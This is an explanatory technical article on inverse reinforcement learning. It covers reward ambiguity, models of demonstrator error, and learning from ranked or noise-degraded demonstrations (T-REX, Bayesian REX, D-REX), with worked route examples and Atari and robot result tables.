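# Inverse reinforcement learning from more than demonstrations: comparisons, language and models of demonstrator error

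## What can be inferred from demonstrations, and what do they leave undecided?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from how they behave. These methods start from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone attempting a task, and produce a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. That suits chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, better than it suits household work. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the older example of cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which most people can demonstrate although nobody quite knows how to score it.

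Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it two years later. By then, economists had spent more than a decade estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices, which they called "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same formulas. The largest real application they know of estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

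Demonstrations have two weaknesses as evidence of what people want. Many different reward functions fit any given record of behaviour, and because people make mistakes, a reward function that accurately describes what they did may not match what they wanted. Researchers have therefore supplemented demonstrations with comparisons between attempts, instructions and reasons in ordinary language, and explicit models of how demonstrators go wrong.

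### States, returns and features

Most work on IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the person or machine takes an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is its return. For long tasks, authors usually multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

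Much of the literature also assumes that the reward is linear. Someone picks a list of features, meaning measurable properties such as speed or distance from a laptop, and each feature gets a weight. If a trajectory collects feature totals f₁, f₂ and f₃, its return is

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

and learning the reward comes down to learning the weights.

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations. It trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with IRL using the example of a driver who shows a robot some routes across a city. A cloned policy reproduces the right turn at a particular junction but gives little guidance at a junction the driver never visited. Small errors also carry the robot into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger errors. A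 reward inferred by IRL, such as one that favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, applies at any junction. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes cloning as learning how an expert solves a task, and IRL as learning why the expert acts that way. The expert's reasons are harder to infer, but more useful when they can be inferred.

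### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and looked for the rewards under which it would be. For a linear reward the condition is short. Write μ(π) for the feature totals that a policy π collects on average, and π* for the demonstrator's policy. Then weights w explain the behaviour if

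w · μ(π*) ≥ w · μ(π) for every other policy π.

Setting every weight to zero satisfies the condition whatever the demonstrator did, because all policies then tie. Doubling all the weights of a solution also gives another solution. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and resolved it by choosing the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear program can find efficiently. This tie-breaking rule is sensible, but nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour supports it, because a person whose best option is only slightly better than the next behaves, if optimal, exactly like a person whose best option is far better.

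Besides zeros and rescalings, demonstrations leave a third ambiguity, called reward shaping. If h is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding γh(next state) − h(current state) to the reward at every step leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The added terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory until only the value of h at the start remains, so every policy's expected return from that start shifts by the same amount. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the matching theorem from economics that shaping is the only ambiguity left in a reward over states and actions when the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise in people's choices are all known. This ambiguity remains however rich the data. Rawat and Rust give the example of using the logarithm of the probability with which a person takes each action as the reward function, which fits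 the person's behaviour perfectly but gives no insight into the person.

Inferring the wrong reward matters little if a robot only has to do as well as its demonstrator in the same environment. For linear rewards with weights of total length at most 1, Gammelli and colleagues show that if a learner's average feature totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, its expected return is also within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are.

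The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Two rewards that differ by shaping lead to the same behaviour under the old transition probabilities but can lead to different behaviour under new ones, for instance after a road closes. This dependence on the environment can also help resolve the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. They call the chance to run such experiments a luxury, which seems right. The ambiguity also matters when the aim is to do better than the teacher, because the learner must then rank behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

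One response is to keep the whole feasible reward set, meaning all reward functions consistent with the evidence and the stated assumptions, rather than look for a single reward function. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines this set for a demonstrator who always chooses the best action and for two kinds of demonstrator who choose at random but lean towards better actions. Under each of these three assumptions, the set contains more than one reward function. Any extra piece of evidence can be judged by how much of the set it removes.

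### Demonstrators who are not perfect

It is unrealistic to assume that people always act optimally. If a driver sometimes takes a worse road, there may be no reward except zero under which all the recorded routes are optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced the requirement of optimality with a probability for each trajectory. The method uses the distribution with maximum entropy among those whose average feature totals equal the demonstrators' averages, so it assumes nothing beyond that match. In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain outcome, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(w · f), where f is the route's feature totals and w is the reward weights. Routes with equal returns are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its return.

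The algorithm fits the weights by correcting them repeatedly. It raises the weight on motorway if the demonstrators covered more motorway than the current weights predict, and lowers the weight on hard left turns if they made fewer of them than predicted. It stops when the predictions match the records.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whom they tracked by GPS for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles, on a road map of over 300,000 segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the learned weights shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route, and 75.3% for a method that builds on Ng and Russell's and looks for a wide margin between the demonstrated route and the others. These gains are real but modest, and they are gains in prediction. Tran, Bui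 and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn against treating a match with observed paths as a recovery of preferences, because of the ambiguity described above. A wrong reward from the feasible set would have scored just as well on the same test.

The exponential rule is an instance of the Boltzmann model, which most later work takes as its starting point. It says that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its return):

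P(option i) = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which is usually used to fit rewards to comparisons.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the Boltzmann model with a prior, a probability assigned to each reward function before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives

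P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

so the result is a spread of belief over rewards instead of one chosen reward. The prior is the place for outside knowledge, such as the expectation that most states carry little reward. It does the tie-breaking too, but in the open. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the single most probable reward under one particular prior. They also tested their method on random artificial problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated demonstrators that had stopped learning a little early or that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did. The simulated errors were mild, though, and mild errors are the case that a "mostly right, sometimes wrong" model ought to handle.

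Ziebart and colleagues apply the formula to whole trajectories, while Ramachandran and Amir apply it to single actions, scoring each by the best expected return still available after it. Applying it to single actions can give trajectories with equal return different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road before they fork. The formula gives each route a probability of one third when it is applied to whole routes, but if it is applied road by road, the lone route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

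In either version, β and the size of the reward enter only as a product. Weights of (2, 2, 1) with β = 1 and weights of (4, 4, 2) with β = ½ therefore give any particular choice the same probability, so we cannot tell from behaviour whether a person is careful and cares a little or is careless and cares a lot. Researchers usually fix one of the two by convention, often β = 1, and the weights are meaningful only relative to that convention. Economists do the same with a noise scale σ, the inverse of β, and Tran and colleagues list this normalisation among the conditions for interpreting fitted weights. Fixing β sets the scale but doesn't account for mistakes that depart from the Boltzmann pattern, and behaviour alone cannot in general separate a person's errors from their aims.

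### Three routes

For example, a driver can take one of three routes. The features of a route are the numbers of fast stretches, scenic stretches and petrol stations along it, with A = (2, 2, 1), B = (3, 0, 0) and C = (0, 3, 0). The driver takes A.

Suppose first that petrol stations don't matter (w₃ = 0) and that the driver chooses perfectly. Choosing A over B means that 2w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 3w₁, so w₂ is at least half of w₁. Choosing A over C means that w₂ is at most twice w₁. The ratio w₂/w₁ therefore lies between ½ and 2. A perfect chooser's decisions depend only on the direction of the weights, so the possibilities can be drawn as directions on a plane. Those consistent with the driver's choice form a wedge of about 37 degrees out of 360. This one choice rules out about nine tenths of the possibilities but doesn't settle whether the driver prefers fast roads or scenic ones.

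Now the driver adds the comparison that B is better than C. That requires w₁ ≥ w₂, which cuts the wedge exactly in half, to about 18 degrees. Comparing A with B instead would have added nothing, because the driver's own choice had already implied that A is better.

If petrol stations can also count, the weights (0, 0, 1), which describe a driver who cares about nothing else, explain the choice of A, since A is the only route that passes one. The comparison between B and C does little to rule out this kind of explanation. It excludes (0, 0, 1) if B must be strictly better, but (0.1, 0, 1) fits all the evidence so far. An instruction that petrol stations are irrelevant would set w₃ to zero and rule out all these explanations at once. Comparisons could achieve something similar only if there were routes to compare that differed in petrol stations and in little else.

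So far the driver has chosen correctly. Now suppose the true weights are (1, 0.8, 0), which lie inside the 18-degree wedge. The returns are 3.6 for A, 3.0 for B and 2.4 for C, so A is best, but the driver takes B by mistake. If we assume the driver always chooses perfectly, B must be best, so w₂ is at most half of w₁. This rules out the true ratio of 0.8, and no later evidence can restore it. If the driver takes A on the next trip, the only non-zero weights consistent with both trips (with w₃ still zero) are those in which w₂ is exactly half of w₁ and the two routes tie.

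Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the true weights give A a probability of about 0.54, B about 0.30 and C about 0.16, so taking B is an unremarkable mistake. Rival weights of (1, 0.2, 0), under which B is best, give B a probability of 0.61, so the mistake roughly doubles the odds in favour of the rival. Two later trips by route A are enough to make the true weights more likely again. These results depend on the assumed β. At β = 10, the same mistake would multiply the odds by about 400, because a driver that reliable would almost never take B under the true weights.

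Even a good model of error and plenty of trips leave some things undecided. The table compares the true weights with (0.2, 0, 0.8), which describe someone who slightly favours fast roads and strongly favours petrol stations.

| Route | Features | Return under (1, 0.8, 0) | Return under (0.2, 0, 0.8) | Probability at β = 1, under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| B | (3, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
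| C | (0, 3, 0) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.16 |

The Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between returns, which are the same here under both sets of weights. Even a million trips over these three routes would not help tell the two sets apart. Adding a fourth route with three petrol stations and no fast or scenic road, (0, 0, 3), would make them predict different choices, because its return is the lowest of the four under the true weights (0) and the highest under the alternative (2.4).

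Reward ambiguity and demonstrator error are separate problems, and *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats them separately. Reward ambiguity means that several rewards fit the evidence even when the model of the demonstrator is exactly right. When demonstrators make mistakes, a wrong model of how they choose can rule out the true reward.

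Instructions and reasons reduce ambiguity. Telling the learner to ignore petrol stations rules out the alternative in the table, but a learner that assumes perfect choices is still just as misled by the trip along B. An explicit model of error accounts for that mistaken trip, though it doesn't resolve the ambiguity about petrol stations. Comparisons mainly reduce ambiguity, but they can also help with error, because people can often recognise a better attempt that they failed to make. The driver who took B may still say afterwards that A was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) built on that possibility in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, because standard IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear near-optimal and so limits the learner to the demonstrator's level of performance. However, people also make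 mistakes when comparing. If the driver judges routes with the same β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives only a 65% chance that they prefer A to B.

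## How can ranked demonstrations lead to better performance than the demonstrator's?

Suppose someone steers a walking robot three times, and it covers one metre, two metres and three metres before it falls. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function under which these attempts are close to the best possible. A reward for walking about two metres meets this condition well, and a learner that maximises it will walk about two metres. Methods that match the demonstrator's feature totals have the same limit.

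If the person adds that the longest walk was the best and the shortest the worst, a reward for walking two metres no longer fits. A reward that grows with distance does, and under it a ten-metre walk would score higher than any of the demonstrations. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), a method by Brown and colleagues, looks for a reward that explains a ranking of the demonstrations in this way. Going from three metres to ten is extrapolation, and the ranking doesn't prove it right, because a reward that rises up to four metres and then falls would explain the same ranking. T-REX therefore relies on the trend within the demonstrations continuing beyond them.

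### From a ranking to a policy

T-REX starts with demonstrations in order from worst to best. It needs only the states, not the demonstrator's actions. A neural network gives each state a reward, and the sum over a trajectory is the predicted return R̂. The Bradley–Terry model turns two predicted returns into the probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i:

P(j better than i) = exp(R̂ⱼ) / (exp(R̂ᵢ) + exp(R̂ⱼ))

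Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log P over all pairs in which trajectory j ranks above trajectory i, where P is the predicted probability of that ranking. If the network predicts a return of 2 for the better trajectory and 1 for the worse, P is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the predictions are reversed, the pair adds 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere gives all trajectories the same return, so it cannot explain why one ranks above another.

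Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a network on images. Brown and colleagues therefore cut random snippets of equal length from two demonstrations and ranked them in the same order as the demonstrations. For most Atari games they made 6,000 such pairs, with each snippet 50 to 100 observations long. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good game can contain stretches of bad play. They also required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the one from the worse game, to avoid comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one. This rule favours rewards that rise as the game goes on.

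In the last step, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward. T-REX does this once, whereas classical IRL has to find a good policy again each time it revises the reward, which takes much more computation. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) combined the same comparison model with Bayesian inference. The resulting method, Bayesian REX, sampled 100,000 reward functions for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics card for each reward function.

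### The Atari test

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent at early points in its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network, then trained a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

The table shows the results and those of a second experiment, in which paid online workers ranked the same demonstrations. The last column comes from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), in which Brown, Goo and Niekum trained agents in seven of the games on a constant reward of 1 per time step.

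| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% | −5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% | 1 |
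| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% | 624 |

Given the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. It also beat each of two imitation methods in seven games. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score, which someone with only a ranking wouldn't have.

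The constant reward contains no information from the demonstrations, but it also beat the best demonstration given to T-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. (The two papers used nearly the same training procedure, so their results are roughly comparable.) In many Atari games, staying alive is enough to score moderately well, and T-REX rescales its learned rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so its agents always gain something by surviving. Beating the demonstrator is therefore weak evidence that T-REX has learned the demonstrator's goal. Better evidence comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where the constant reward scored almost nothing, and from Breakout, where T-REX scored about three times as much as the constant reward.

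The Q\*bert score is also less impressive than it looks. The agent learned to earn points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game. T-REX scored zero on Hero, a maze game in which the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three simulated robots. They again ranked the demonstrations by true return, and they judged the learned policies by how far the robot travelled. The HalfCheetah demonstrations covered at most 12.5 units of distance. T-REX covered 46.9, and an agent given the true reward covered about 199. The demonstrations showed a crawling robot, and T-REX produced a faster crawl. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX covered 7.3 units, while the best demonstration covered 54.6.

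### Rankings and demonstrations from people

Most of these rankings came from the true score, which a user of IRL lacks. Brown and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by repeatedly swapping neighbouring attempts in the true ranking. T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, or roughly five of the 36 pairs in that experiment. These errors were mild, because swapping neighbours mostly confuses attempts of similar quality.

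The online workers made more mistakes. Six of them judged each pair of Atari videos, and the majority answer became the label. After dropping ties and pairs where most workers were unsure, Brown and colleagues had 54 to 59 labels per game. They reported 63% to 88% accuracy for these labels, although their appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The Beam Rider result is hard to attribute to the ranking, because labels not much more accurate than chance did slightly better than perfect ones, and a constant reward did better than either. In Enduro, where survival alone earns nothing, the workers' labels reduced the score from 587 to almost zero.

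T-REX had mixed results with human demonstrations. Brown and colleagues used 12 novice demonstrations for each of five Atari games, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored lower in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600. Like Hero, both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims.

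Later work suggests that a small number of rankings can be enough if they are correct. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, used T-REX to add rewards to a fixed set of recorded behaviour, then trained policies on the recordings alone. Across 12 sets of simulated robot data, the policies' total score was 963 with 5% of the trajectories ranked, 960 with all of them ranked, and 992 with the true reward. Here too the ranking came from the true reward. Outside simulation, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, learned a reward from a small number of ranked, imperfect demonstrations and used it on a physical surgical task, where it was more robust than pure imitation.

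People can also produce a ranking by rating each attempt once. For 12 attempts this takes 12 judgements, whereas comparing every pair takes 66. A rating can also record that two attempts are both bad, which a comparison cannot. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) fit a reward to ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" by penalising the difference between each attempt's rating and its predicted rank. In their study with human raters, their method beat an earlier rating-based method on two robot tasks, even though the participants' ratings varied widely. They also proved that if the ratings contain no mistakes and the network can represent the true reward, the best-fitting rewards are exactly those that put the rating classes in the right order.

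### A condition that guarantees improvement

Brown, Goo and Niekum proved a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator. It applies to a learned reward that is linear in its features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1:

J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

Here J(π\*) is the expected return of an optimal policy and J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward, so the left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap. The feature mismatch ε_Φ is the largest difference between the optimal and learned policies in any one discounted feature total. The reward error ‖ε‖ is the largest difference between the true and learned rewards in any state.

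The proof bounds the gap between the learner's performance and the optimal policy's. Part of that gap comes from the two policies collecting different features, and this part is at most ε_Φ because the weights add up to at most 1. The rest comes from errors in the reward. An error of at most ‖ε‖ at every step, discounted by γ each time, adds up to at most ‖ε‖/(1 − γ). This term is doubled because the error can overstate the learned policy's return while understating the optimal policy's. If the two parts together are smaller than the demonstrator's gap, the learner outperforms the demonstrator.

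For example, with γ = 0.95, a reward error of 0.01 and a feature mismatch of 0.1, the right side is 0.1 + 0.02/0.05 = 0.5, so the demonstrator must fall short of optimal by more than 0.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so this requirement isn't demanding. With γ = 0.99, the same errors require a gap of more than 2.1, out of a highest possible return of 100.

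The condition is of limited practical use, because checking it requires the true reward and the optimal policy, and anyone who had those wouldn't need IRL. It also guarantees only that the learner beats the average demonstration; to guarantee beating the best one, J(D) must be the best one's return. The ranking doesn't appear in the formula and helps only if it reduces the reward error. That error is the maximum over all states, including those that no demonstration reached, whereas training on a ranking only checks whether the learned reward orders the demonstrations correctly. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) similarly criticises T-REX for fixing the reward before optimising a policy, because the policy can then reach states that the demonstrations never covered.

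### How much a ranking narrows the possible rewards

For a linear reward with weights w, the comparison "j is better than i" means w · (fⱼ − fᵢ) > 0, where f stands for a trajectory's feature totals. The weights that satisfy this form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) likewise treats comparisons as linear constraints that shrink the set of feasible rewards. Brown, Goo and Niekum measure ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights that satisfy every constraint, and they limit the size of the weights to keep that volume finite.

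A total ranking of all policies provably never leaves more ambiguity about the reward function than knowing only the optimal policy. Knowing the optimal policy implies that it is at least as good as each of the others. The total ranking implies this and also orders the others among themselves. These extra constraints can only shrink the volume of possible reward functions or leave it unchanged. The extra information matters if, for example, a road closes and the learner has to pick the second-best route.

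A ranking of a dozen poor attempts, however, contains far less information than a total ranking of all policies. Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared learning from ranked random walks with learning from optimal demonstrations in 100 random grid worlds with four features. Each learner received the same number of examples, and the walks were ranked by the true reward. With two examples each, the policy learned from ranked walks had a return 1.78 below the best possible, compared with 0.04 below for the policy learned from optimal demonstrations. With five, the losses were 0.42 and 0.03. With ten, both were about 0.02, so the ranked walks were as useful as the optimal demonstrations, though the ranking contained no mistakes.

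Brown, Goo and Niekum also estimated how quickly comparisons reduce ambiguity. If each comparison halves the remaining volume, k comparisons leave 1/2ᵏ of the original, so removing 99% takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6, or about seven comparisons. The first comparison halves the volume, but later ones may remove much less, or nothing, as with the comparison of routes A and B in the driver example.

Suppose there are two features, the feature differences point in random directions and every answer is correct. A wrong set of weights at an angle θ from the true one is consistent with one comparison with probability 1 − θ/π, and with k comparisons with probability (1 − θ/π)ᵏ. The average over all angles is 1/(k + 1), so seven comparisons leave an average of one eighth of the possible weights, and 99 are needed to get down to 1%. With four features, seven comparisons leave about 4%, and the more features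 there are, the closer each early comparison comes to halving the possibilities. Most of the remaining weights are close to the true ones, which makes them less harmful.

Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge that they cannot sample random half-spaces in practice, and real rankings are less informative. A correct ranking of 12 demonstrations contains 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55. Demonstrations by one person also tend to be similar, and comparing them reveals little about features that hardly differ between them. Choosing comparisons well can reduce the number needed. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied n items placed in a space of d dimensions and ranked by their distance from an unknown point. Identifying the full ranking took almost all of the pairs when comparisons were chosen at random, but slightly more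 than d log n on average when each choice depended on earlier answers.

### What a correct ranking leaves undecided

Even a perfect ranking gives only the order of outcomes, and when chance is involved, it also matters how much each outcome is worth. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The ranking is the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, with winning first, the safe option second and losing last. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

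Mistakes in the comparisons can supply the missing information. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that noisy comparisons can leave less ambiguity than perfect ones if the noise follows the Boltzmann model exactly, because the frequency of mistakes then reveals how far apart two returns are. Estimating that frequency requires many answers to the same question, and the majority vote that Brown and colleagues used for the online workers' labels discards it.

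Comparisons of equal-length snippets also can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. As Knox and colleagues point out, the constant changes both snippets' returns equally, so it doesn't affect the probability of any comparison. But in a game that can end early or late, it can determine whether playing well or merely staying alive earns the higher return. Knox and colleagues also question whether people judge snippets by summed reward. Most people would prefer the driving of a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape to that of a car speeding towards a wall, even though only the scraped car has lost any reward so far. In their experiment, a model based on how far each snippet fell short of optimal decisions fitted human preferences better than one based on summed reward. The two models agree for complete attempts from the same start with no chance involved,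 so the problem for T-REX lies in its use of snippets rather than in ranking whole demonstrations.

These gaps can cause a learned reward to overrate a useless policy. Brown, Coleman and colleagues gave Bayesian REX the same 12 Beam Rider demonstrations that T-REX had used, then evaluated a policy that does nothing, which keeps the game running for almost 100,000 steps and scores 0. The do-nothing policy had an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy that actually scored about 2,600. However, the risk was visible in the spread of predictions, since the do-nothing policy's predicted return was −1,557 or lower under the most pessimistic 5% of the reward functions.

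In Breakout, that kind of caution favored the worse policy. A policy with a true score of 401 had a pessimistic estimate of −370, while one that never released the ball had an estimate of 1. The best demonstration had scored only 32, and none had reached the top layers of bricks, so the ranking was consistent with only the lower bricks being worth hitting. Brown, Coleman and colleagues then added one game by each policy to the ranking, placing the high-scoring policy's game at the top and the other's at the bottom. The pessimistic estimates changed to 289 for the high-scoring policy and −13.5 for the other.

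## Can the ranking be produced without asking anyone?

The rankings so far came from paid workers, researchers or, most often, the true score. Attempts can also be ranked without anyone judging them individually. A learner's later attempts are usually better than its earlier ones, and random actions usually make a competent policy worse. Neither pattern always holds, so these rankings can be wrong.

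### Ranking by time

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX with robot demonstrations ranked by time instead of by return. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent that they saved at intervals during training, and they ranked each demonstration by when the agent was saved. With the worst set of HalfCheetah demonstrations, the resulting policy travelled 51.4 units under the time ranking and 46.9 under the true one. With two better sets, it travelled 54.9 and 154.7 units under the time ranking, and 61.6 and 143.4 under the true one. On Hopper, the time ranking did worse than the true one for two of the three sets but still beat the best demonstration every time. It failed on the better set of Ant demonstrations, where the true ranking had also failed.

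So time order can replace a human ranking with little loss when the learner improves fairly steadily. But it requires recordings from when the learner was still bad at the task, and it doesn't help with a demonstrator who has stopped improving.

Other methods use how a learner changes, not only the order of its attempts. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update moves the learner's policy in the direction that raises its return fastest, and they infer the reward from a sequence of policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's trajectories, but it assumes a small, known learning rate. These assumptions are more realistic for a computer program than for a person.

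Moments within a single attempt can also be ranked by when they happened. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a network to predict how far apart in time two frames of an expert's video are, and uses the predicted progress from one frame to the next as a reward. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains a vision–language model to put the frames of expert videos in order. A robot is then rewarded when the model's ordering of its recent frames matches their actual order. Both methods treat whatever the expert did next as progress, including any detours.

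### Ranking by noise

Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), a method by Brown, Goo and Niekum, makes its own ranking by deliberately spoiling the demonstrator's behaviour. It has five steps:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone many times at several noise levels. At noise level ε, each action is random with probability ε and the clone's own choice otherwise.
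3. Rank every run above all runs with more noise. Runs at the same noise level tie.
4. Fit a reward function to these pairs with T-REX's ranking loss.
5. Train a policy on that reward function by reinforcement learning.

Noise should show which features the demonstrator was working to produce. If a robot covers less ground as its actions become more random, covering ground is probably part of the goal. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, it probably doesn't matter.

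For tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, Brown, Goo and Niekum used 20 evenly spaced noise levels with five runs at each. For Atari games, they used five levels from 0.02 to 1 with 20 runs at each. Each setup produced 100 ranked runs from very few demonstrations. Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions for cloning. It also needs an environment where a machine can safely act at random, such as a simulator.

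D-REX assumes that the clone performs better than random play and that more noise makes it perform worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum supported the second assumption with a simple calculation. Suppose that each state has one right action out of n, and that the clone picks it with probability q. At noise level ε, the expected share of wrong actions is

(1 − q)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n

With q = 0.6 and n = 4, the share is 40% without noise, 57.5% at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 1. It rises with noise whenever the clone picks the right action more often than chance would (q > 1/n).

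The calculation treats q as the same in every state and counts wrong actions without accounting for how much harm each one does. Brown, Goo and Niekum also considered how a clone's errors compound, and showed that an upper limit on the resulting loss rises with noise. That doesn't prove that the loss itself rises. Their experiments provide better evidence, since average performance fell almost steadily as they added noise in all nine tasks.

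Their Atari experiments had an exception at very low noise, because a clone with no randomness often got stuck. In Breakout, it might never release a new ball after losing one. A little noise helps, so they set the lowest Atari noise level at 0.02. They also added four runs per game in which the player does nothing, and placed these at the bottom of the ranking by hand. Without these runs, the learned reward often gave agents a little for staying alive, and some sat at the start screen collecting it. Ranking the runs last relies on a human judgement that doing nothing is bad, which is safe for most games. Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge that adding them brings in some knowledge of the task.

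### How well D-REX performed

The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. The clone learned from one demonstration of 1,000 steps for each MuJoCo robot and from ten demonstrations for each Atari game. The table compares D-REX with the clone and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

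| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 62 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 365 | 1,123 |

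D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks without any human comparisons. As with T-REX, the scores come from the best of three training runs.

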